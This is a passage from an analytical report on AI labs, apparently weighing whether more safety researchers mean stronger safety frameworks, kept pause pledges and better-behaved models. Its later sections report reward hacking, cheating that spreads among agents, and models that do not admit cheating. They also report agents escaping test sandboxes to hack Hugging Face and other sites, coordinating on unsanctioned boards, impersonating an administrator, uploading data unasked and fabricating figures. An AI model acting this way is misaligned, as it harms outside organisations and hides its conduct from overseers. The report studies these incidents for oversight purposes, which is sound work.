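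Five of the twelve companies are also in the AI Safety Index. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. For these five, the correlation between SaferAI's scores and publications is 0.70, compared with 0.90 for their index scores. With so few companies, Google DeepMind's drop from third place in the index to fourth in SaferAI's ratings accounts for the whole difference. SaferAI says Meta made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on wording that leaves it free to decide later. It also says other ratings place Google DeepMind above Meta because they include factors such as research output.

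Google DeepMind scored three times as much as xAI in the AI Safety Index, but only four points more in SaferAI's rating. In SaferAI's rating, both scored 22% for identifying risks and 21% for analysing them. xAI was slightly better on governance, so Google DeepMind's whole lead came from its plans for reducing risks, where it scored 27% and xAI scored 5%. Having dozens of safety researchers evidently doesn't guarantee a much stronger written framework.

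Agreement between the two ratings is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute took its safety-framework indicators from SaferAI and used some of the evidence SaferAI had collected, though its own panel did the grading. SaferAI's scores are older and cover the framework Anthropic had before it dropped its unilateral pause pledge in February 2026.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a rating from outside the safety field, scores thirteen companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their policies for whistleblowers. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The AI Safety Index doesn't provide this kind of consistency check.

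IBM scored highest, with 95 out of 100, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14, and Mistral was just above them. The team was measuring openness and had no particular interest in extinction risk, but it also put xAI and Mistral near the bottom.

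Eight of the nine labs in the AI Safety Index, all except Z.ai, also appear in this rating. Based on the order in which Wan and colleagues list them, the correlation between transparency and safety publications is about 0.85, compared with 0.95 between the AI Safety Index and publications for the same eight labs. Much of the original 0.90 correlation could therefore arise because labs that publish safety research also publish the policies and test results that reviewers grade. Safety researchers may be the ones who persuade a lab to be so open, but neither rating includes evidence about who made that decision.

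## Do these labs adopt stronger safety policies, and do they keep them?

Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index have published a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai haven't. The three labs with many safety researchers published first, well before any law required it. All three, and Meta, have since weakened their promises to stop if a model became too dangerous.

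### Who published first

METR, an organization outside the labs, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. The table shows when each lab followed, which version of its framework the Future of Life Institute gave its panel in June 2026, and how the panel graded it.

| Lab | First framework | Version graded | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 3.2 (April 2026) | B- |
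| OpenAI | December 2023 | 2 (April 2025) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 3.1 (April 2026) | C |
| Meta | February 2025 | 2 (April 2026) | C- |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | D |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | None | None | D- |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | None | None | F |

Labs publish their safety policies in the company's name, so outsiders seldom know who drafted them. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, because Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of its policy, and Dragan is an alignment researcher. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped its own policy would start a "race to the top", and it takes some credit for the similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted over the following months. Those two labs could equally have taken the idea from METR.

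The order in which labs adopted safety frameworks is good evidence that safety researchers influence adoption. No law required a framework in 2023. Money doesn't explain the order either, since Meta is far richer than Anthropic or OpenAI and published its framework more than a year after them. A selection effect is harder to rule out. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute about its "origin as a safety research lab", so its founders' caution may explain both why it has safety researchers and why it adopted a policy.

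Having a framework is no longer unusual. METR's count of twelve means that at least seven companies outside the index have one too.

### A framework without a safety team

xAI's framework shows how much a lab can write with hardly any safety researchers. It covers malicious use and loss of control, and it defines a catastrophe in numbers: a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on a set of harmless and restricted questions, and it set a numerical limit for the risk that remains once the safeguards are on. The other labs mostly describe their thresholds in words, which the panel criticised.

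xAI gives no account of what happens when a model exceeds a limit. It ties no particular safeguard to the limits, names nobody who decides on a release, and describes no body that checks the decision. It also argues that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh a risk that a benchmark has identified. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They gave xAI a D, one step above the grade of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework at all.

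The other labs don't fit well with the idea that the missing parts are the ones only a safety team could run. Google DeepMind has dozens of safety researchers, but its framework doesn't name a decision-maker or describe an audit, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls its new governance section thin. Meta has few safety researchers, yet it names its Chief AI Officer as the person who approves releases. Anthropic goes furthest, since a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on training and release, and about once a year the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures.

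### Summit promises and laws

A lab might also publish a framework because it promised governments that it would. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Mistral, Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) and all five labs that now have frameworks. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI both published their first versions that month, so the promise explains their adoption better than their small safety staffs do. It doesn't explain Anthropic's or OpenAI's frameworks, which came before the promise. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit and may have been preparing for it.

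Signing didn't guarantee that a company would publish a framework. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute still found none from Mistral or Z.ai. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud also signed separate commitments, from a research institute under China's industry ministry, that ask companies to appoint an AI safety leader and set up specialised teams. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud haven't published a framework either. Z.ai's case also shows that a company can have a safety team without publishing a framework, at least when the team works on product safety.

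The laws came later and are more specific. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must describe its thresholds, apply safeguards based on its test results, and review whether those safeguards are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also review its framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, contain very similar duties, and Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it agree to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;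 loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

These rules have changed what labs write. Anthropic now has a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for its legal duties. It uses the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, and it covers exactly the European code's four risks, including two that the company's older voluntary policy leaves out, cyberattacks and manipulation. Any lab with the same duties would have had to write something similar, whoever worked there, so safety researchers can't take all the credit for the detail in recent frameworks.

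The state provisions that the Future of Life Institute sets out require a lab to follow its own published rules, but none requires it to stop training a dangerous model. Having to follow its own rules gives a lab a reason to promise less. That may help explain why Anthropic and Meta weakened their pledges in early 2026, just after California's law took effect. But Google DeepMind and OpenAI had weakened theirs before California passed the law.

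### How the pledges changed

In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Several labs once had similar promises in their own frameworks.

Anthropic's was the clearest. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and more dangerous models needed a higher level. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records how the company adjusted the surrounding rules:

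- Version 2.0 (October 2024) allowed six months instead of three between full assessments and dropped a fixed safety margin below the thresholds. It also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.
- Version 2.1 (March 2025) dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time Anthropic had built models at the level below. It added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes.
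- Version 2.2 (May 2025) stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into use that same month.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed it. Anthropic now commits to delaying only for a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all its research staff or that comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and only in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that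 argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. If several labs have similarly capable models and one is careless, Anthropic isn't committed to delaying, although it says it would "strongly consider" it. Version 3.4, of July 2026, resolved an ambiguity in the doubling condition by choosing the looser reading. Anthropic won't treat the condition as met if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is steady or slowing.

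OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, ruled out further development of a model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. The April 2025 version still provides for halting development at the Critical threshold, but OpenAI can now adjust its requirements in response to other developers' releases. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the overall risk of severe harm doesn't increase, and keep its safeguards more protective than those of the other developers. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the last two conditions.

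In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The same day, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first at that level for any OpenAI model, and announced stronger safeguards. The new monitoring needed for compliance added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. The rewrite could make the rules stricter, but OpenAI began it just as the most demanding rule was about to apply for the first time.

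With each revision, Google DeepMind's safety framework covered more dangers but weakened its commitment to pause. *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions. In version 1.0, the company said it would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Version 2.0 (February 2025) addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims, but it also made the company's adherence depend partly on whether others adopted similar protections. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that version 3.0 (September 2025) added harmful manipulation and the risk of a model resisting shutdown. Version 3.1 (April 2026) added a lower tier of thresholds for significant but not severe harm, and tighter security against insiders. One reviewer told the Future of Life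 Institute that Google DeepMind had by then effectively voided its earlier pause commitments.

Meta changed its wording most plainly. Version 1.1 of its framework said that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company couldn't reduce the risk, "we will stop development". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in April 2026, refers instead to a table of measures, and the instruction for a critical model has changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta also changed its test for danger from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one, which more models could do. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous", which is a fair description of what Meta looks for but not of what it promises to do about it.

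xAI isn't among the labs that weakened a pledge, but it had little to weaken.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic gives the fullest defence of these changes. It argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together, so if one lab stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that the lab that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI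 also argued in December 2026 that a lab holding back alone can fall behind, although it had paused some of its own work that year.

Anthropic had other reasons besides competition. It had expected that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear warning to everyone, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and those results don't show whether the risk is low or high. A longer laboratory trial was inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. A single company might also be unable to implement the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but it preferred to admit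 the problem.

Whether a lone pause would reduce risk depends on how other labs respond. Suppose, hypothetically, that one lab's models account for 20 units of risk and everyone else's for 80. If the lab stops, the total falls from 100 to 80, unless its absence makes the others more dangerous. The pause backfires only if their risk rises above 100, an increase of more than a quarter. A lab with great influence over its rivals or governments might make that much difference, but it would have to show that it does. This is easier to argue when the lab's share of the risk is smaller, because a smaller increase elsewhere would outweigh the benefit of pausing.

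A lab can also cite its safety researchers as a reason to continue, since a pause would cut them off from the most advanced models. Every lab can make this argument at the same time. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all expressed support for a verifiable pause that companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would begin together. None of the companies has committed to pausing first.

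The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers saw the revised policy as a broken promise, and that some had stopped giving any weight to lab commitments. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Williams and Freund were more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They preferred honesty about the policy's limits to promises that Anthropic wouldn't keep, but worried that rivals might use the change as an excuse.

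Anthropic withdrew the pledge openly, so strictly speaking it didn't break it. Anthropic also says it has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it would have to stop while careless rivals continued. But it already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. A promise to stop is only useful if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic gave this one up as that situation came closer.

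### Do labs follow the rules they still have?

The frameworks have changed some behaviour. Anthropic says it developed classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous questions and answers, because it needed them to meet its policy's ASL-3 standard, and that it could do so at reasonable cost. The filters exist, but this account of why they were built is the company's own.

In the 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked how fully each company had put its framework into practice. Google DeepMind answered "fully implemented", Anthropic and Meta "substantially implemented", and OpenAI "in progress". The institute asked companies that chose "substantially implemented" to name the missing elements, but the published answers from Anthropic and Meta list none.

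These answers aren't enough to rank the labs. Google DeepMind gave its answer within seven weeks of publishing version 3.1, while OpenAI was still working on a framework more than a year old. OpenAI may be further behind or just more candid. A framework with few firm requirements is also easier to implement in full, and Google DeepMind's doesn't require an audit or a named decision-maker. Nobody outside the companies has checked any of the answers.

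Several labs have published system cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its card about six weeks later. Two of these three lapses happened at labs with many safety researchers, Google and OpenAI, though xAI's delay was longer than Google's.

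A card can also be on time and incomplete. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether the model they released was the same version that went through the final safety tests. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said it was. Google DeepMind chose the answer that it had modified the model further and had described the changes in its documentation. In the explanation underneath, however, it wrote that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't mention them. It called the changes very minor and said that Gemini 3.0 Pro was its last "new" flagship as far as the framework was concerned. Yet in another answer it cited the card for 3.1 Pro as describing the tests on its "last release of a new model". The changes may have been harmless, but the company was using two definitions of a new model, and the one it applied to the framework required less disclosure. (The published survey gives the same explanation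 under OpenAI's name, apparently by mistake, so OpenAI's own answer is unknown.)

### What safety density predicts

The number of safety researchers at a lab predicts quite well whether it adopted a safety framework early. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the first three frameworks, and the first two appeared before the Seoul promise and the laws. The number of safety researchers is much less useful for predicting whether a lab has a framework today, now that xAI has one and Z.ai doesn't.

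The evidence is mixed on whether labs with more safety researchers write more detailed policies. The panel's grades put the three labs with many safety researchers ahead of Meta, and Meta ahead of xAI, but SaferAI rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind. The laws also account for some of the recent additions to these policies. Clarity about who can stop a release doesn't follow the number of safety researchers, since Meta's framework is clearer on this than Google DeepMind's.

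There is no sign that safety researchers help a lab keep its pause pledge. All four labs that the Future of Life Institute examined on this point weakened theirs, including the three with the most researchers. Those researchers may have argued against the changes or helped write them, and the frameworks don't show which. Weakening a pledge doesn't make these labs worse than the rest, since DeepSeek, for example, has published no framework and so had no pledge to weaken.

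## Do their models behave better, and do they have fewer incidents?

In tests of AI agents, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cheated far less often than xAI's, as one would expect if safety researchers make a lab safer. But another Google model cheated more often than xAI's. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the most serious incidents of 2026, which seems to count against labs with many safety researchers, but a lab that searches harder for incidents will also report more of them.

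### Cheating on ordinary tasks

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Agents sometimes find a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and included a benchmark for this behaviour. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the benchmark, which tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting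 the deletion.

The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others that Faisal reported.

| Model | Lab | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
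| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

If we judge each lab by its best model here, the three with many safety researchers all do much better than xAI. The order among those three is less certain. Gray Swan's margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic could be small. But the gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance.

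Four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, lists their makers as Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai, which has some safety staff, did better than xAI but worse than the best models from the three large labs. That fits the hypothesis too, though Z.ai also has much less money than those labs.

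The number of safety researchers at a lab can't by itself explain the difference between two of Google's models. Google has dozens of safety researchers, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon are 54.8 percentage points apart, which is more than the 50.1 points between OpenAI's best model and xAI's. Google DeepMind would look less safe than xAI to someone who tested only Flash, and safer to someone who tested only Neon.

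The gap does show that a lab can greatly change how often its models cheat. Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, so the company may have put less work into this one's behavior. Or the newer generation may have benefited from better methods. If Google's safety researchers developed those methods, the gap would be evidence that the researchers are useful, but we can't tell from the scores who developed them. Anthropic's models also improved, from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5.

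Gray Swan has some ties to the companies it ranks because it sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It publishes the results for each model and environment but keeps the test questions private so that labs can't train on them. OpenAI's first place would be more convincing if a tester without these ties got a similar result, though none of this suggests that the scores are wrong.

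### Other tests, other winners

Google's newest models are the most resistant to a different danger, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. According to InternetUA, the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and slightly higher for Anthropic's models. It was 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for a model from Nvidia.

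Guessing gives yet another picture. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model makes up an answer to a factual question when it could have admitted that it didn't know. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October, the figure was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The order of the three labs is the exact reverse of their order on cheating. (The firm ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models at their maximum effort setting and Carbon at a lower one, which may affect the comparison.)

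So which of the three labs looks safest depends on the test. That makes it hard to conclude that any of them has a generally better safety team, but there is still a large difference in cheating between their best models and Grok 4.7.

### The British study

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured cheating five months earlier, but only in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, each model had to find a hidden sequence of letters and numbers by hacking into a simulated computer system. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model tried to reach the goal through an action outside the task's scope or one that the rules prohibited. It didn't prompt any model to cheat.

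AISI used a second language model to check the record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning, for cheating. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how many cases it missed. AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases.

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates from 475 runs of each model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The combined rates were about 12.7% for OpenAI and 8.4% for Anthropic. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had the closest rates of any two models from different labs, and the difference of about 11 cheating runs could easily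 be chance.

Anthropic came out ahead here, but OpenAI came out ahead in Gray Swan's test, which used different tasks and models. OpenAI's models may also have improved a great deal between July and November. Forkast reported that METR, testing GPT-5.6 Sol before release, detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. If OpenAI's models did improve, they did so within months, faster than a lab's share of safety researchers would normally change. OpenAI may instead have put its existing staff to work on the problem after that summer's incidents.

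AISI's study can't show whether labs with many safety researchers have better-behaved models, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have many and there is no comparison group. A rate of 8% or 13% might be far better than a lab with almost no safety staff would achieve, or it might be typical of recent models. Cheating also happens outside the labs' own tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that Xbow, a company whose agents look for security holes in clients' systems, had seen its agents do similar things.

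AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how much it cheats. It infers that a lab's training techniques, including its alignment training, strongly influence cheating. Many safety researchers work on alignment training, so they plausibly have a way to reduce cheating. But AISI didn't compare training techniques or examine who developed them.

### From one agent to many

A low rate of misbehavior in tests may not carry over to real use, partly because models can sometimes tell the two apart. Anthropic also warns on its alignment research blog that models may score differently partly because testers didn't find the version of a test most likely to make each model fail.

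Most of these tests also put one agent to work alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94% of the teammates who saw it cheated too. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

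A lab could therefore score below 1% in a test of single agents and still have a serious problem when it runs hundreds together. OpenAI's worst incident of 2026 involved about 1,200 agents in contact with one another.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the tasks. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 700 agents took part over six days. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. The agents reached a limited amount of private data, and OpenAI describes the breach as the most severe activity of this kind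 by its models.

OpenAI didn't discover the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16, as Faisal reported, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were behind it.

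OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of three people, one of them from the research group Redwood Research, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The only account of the whole period is the report that OpenAI, the company responsible, published the same day.

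More incidents became public in September. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that OpenAI's agents had been using an old German wiki as a message board and had impersonated one of its administrators. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) says that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months without disclosing it. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes further cases that outsiders traced. Agents had used other people's access codes to get public crime statistics from an FBI site, and had made almost 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built.

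A week later OpenAI itself disclosed six more incidents. The earliest dated from the previous October, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). In two cases models uploaded material to public file-sharing services without asking the user, and in another a model invented earnings data that it couldn't find. OpenAI also announced that any employee can now report a suspected incident, which the safety and alignment teams will review. It will publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, can take longer.

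The new procedure gives safety researchers a clear role in deciding what the public learns. But it came after outsiders had exposed two of OpenAI's incidents, so bad publicity may be as good an explanation for it as the researchers' influence.

### Claude's unintended actions

Anthropic found its incidents mostly through its own searches. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's confirmation, it disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude was taking hacking tests that an outside partner had built. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the internet.

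Anthropic had found the three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. It missed a fourth, which turned up in August when staff gathering transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the first search had left out. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

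Anthropic considers Claude's behaviour misaligned but narrow. A single copy of Claude acted in each incident, it never tried to hide the evidence, and in some cases it tried to stop the task. This makes the incidents look milder than the Hugging Face breach, but Anthropic is judging its own model. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked.

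The British institute, AISI, found another problem with the same model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 went beyond what AISI had authorised in 9 of 43 test runs (21%), and that its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. AISI published its findings on August 4, and Anthropic published its own analysis in October.

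Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes less serious cases the company observed in its own tests and everyday work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access code, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact, and that it notified each agency and briefed the White House.

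Anthropic was still slow to detect at least one incident. Fortune and The Business Times reported that in July Claude had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

### Why a safer lab can report more incidents

The disclosed incidents are a small part of the total. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report of September 26, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure comes from unnamed sources and covers very different kinds of incidents, including failed attempts to get around safeguards. Some of the testing was designed to make models misbehave. Most of the incidents so far were not known to have caused harm outside the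 labs.

Such a number is less surprising given how many tests the labs run. If a lab ran 500,000 tests and its models misbehaved in 2% of them, it would have 10,000 incidents. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, although the task in those tests was impossible without escaping.

The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on four things:

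reported incidents = runs × incidents per run × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose that Lab A has many safety researchers and Lab B has few. All the figures below are invented.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Incidents per 10,000 runs | 1 | 5 |
| Actual incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Share of incidents detected | 80% | 10% |
| Share of detected incidents disclosed | 50% | 10% |
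| Reported incidents | 40 | 1 |

Lab A reports 40 times as many incidents as Lab B, although both had 100 incidents and Lab A's models are five times safer per run. Even after dividing by the number of runs, Lab A would have 40 reported incidents per million runs and Lab B would have 5, so Lab B would still look eight times safer. Correcting the comparison would also require knowing how many incidents each lab missed or chose not to report.

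Anthropic's September report has rare data on the share of incidents a lab detects. The company's first search found three of the four serious incidents it now knows of. Even though it was actively looking, it missed at least a quarter at first, and the share may be higher because the later, wider search could have missed some too. AISI's study suggests why a less thorough lab might miss most of its incidents. When asked about their cheating, models didn't reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

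The share of incidents that gets disclosed also varies, even at a lab with many safety researchers. OpenAI took about eleven months to publish the earliest of its six incidents, and now promises to publish simple ones in about a week. The number of incidents it reports could therefore rise sharply even if its models behave the same as before.

Better detection can also prevent incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new filter that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic should now detect more attempts but have fewer successful escapes, so its published count could go up or down depending on whether it reports attempts or escapes.

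Public databases don't remove these distortions. Atherton (2026) wrote that the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Some were recent, but editors added others while working through old reports, and their choice of subject produced clusters, such as a batch from Kosovo. A sudden rise in one lab's entries could have a similar cause.

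### Better detection or more dangerous systems?

Labs that report more incidents might also have more of them. OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable models, run them in enormous numbers and test them on hacking. AISI points out that a more capable model can do more damage even if it cheats no more often than a weaker one. On this view, safety researchers at these labs face greater dangers than researchers at other companies do, and the incidents show that they haven't kept up with them.

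If the labs' public record of incidents is long mainly because they are better at detecting incidents, they should find most of them themselves. If it is long mainly because their systems are more dangerous, victims and other outsiders should often find the incidents first.

Anthropic's four break-ins and its October cases fit the explanation that some labs report more incidents because they look for them. The company searched for these incidents, reported them and notified the organisations affected. A lab that never searched its transcripts might have had the same incidents without anyone learning of them. The tens of thousands of lesser incidents under investigation also fit, because only a lab with people and tools for reading transcripts could find so many.

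The Hugging Face breach fits much less well. Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI's safety staff had no part in exposing it. A victim can detect a break-in however many safety researchers the responsible lab employs. The German wiki case is similar, because outsiders found the agents' messages on a public page. If xAI or Mistral had caused a breach on the scale of Hugging Face, the victim would probably have noticed it too, though it might have struggled to find out whose agents were responsible. The absence of a known breach of that size is therefore some evidence that neither company caused one. They may have run fewer capable agents on hacking tasks, though, so it isn't evidence that they are more careful.

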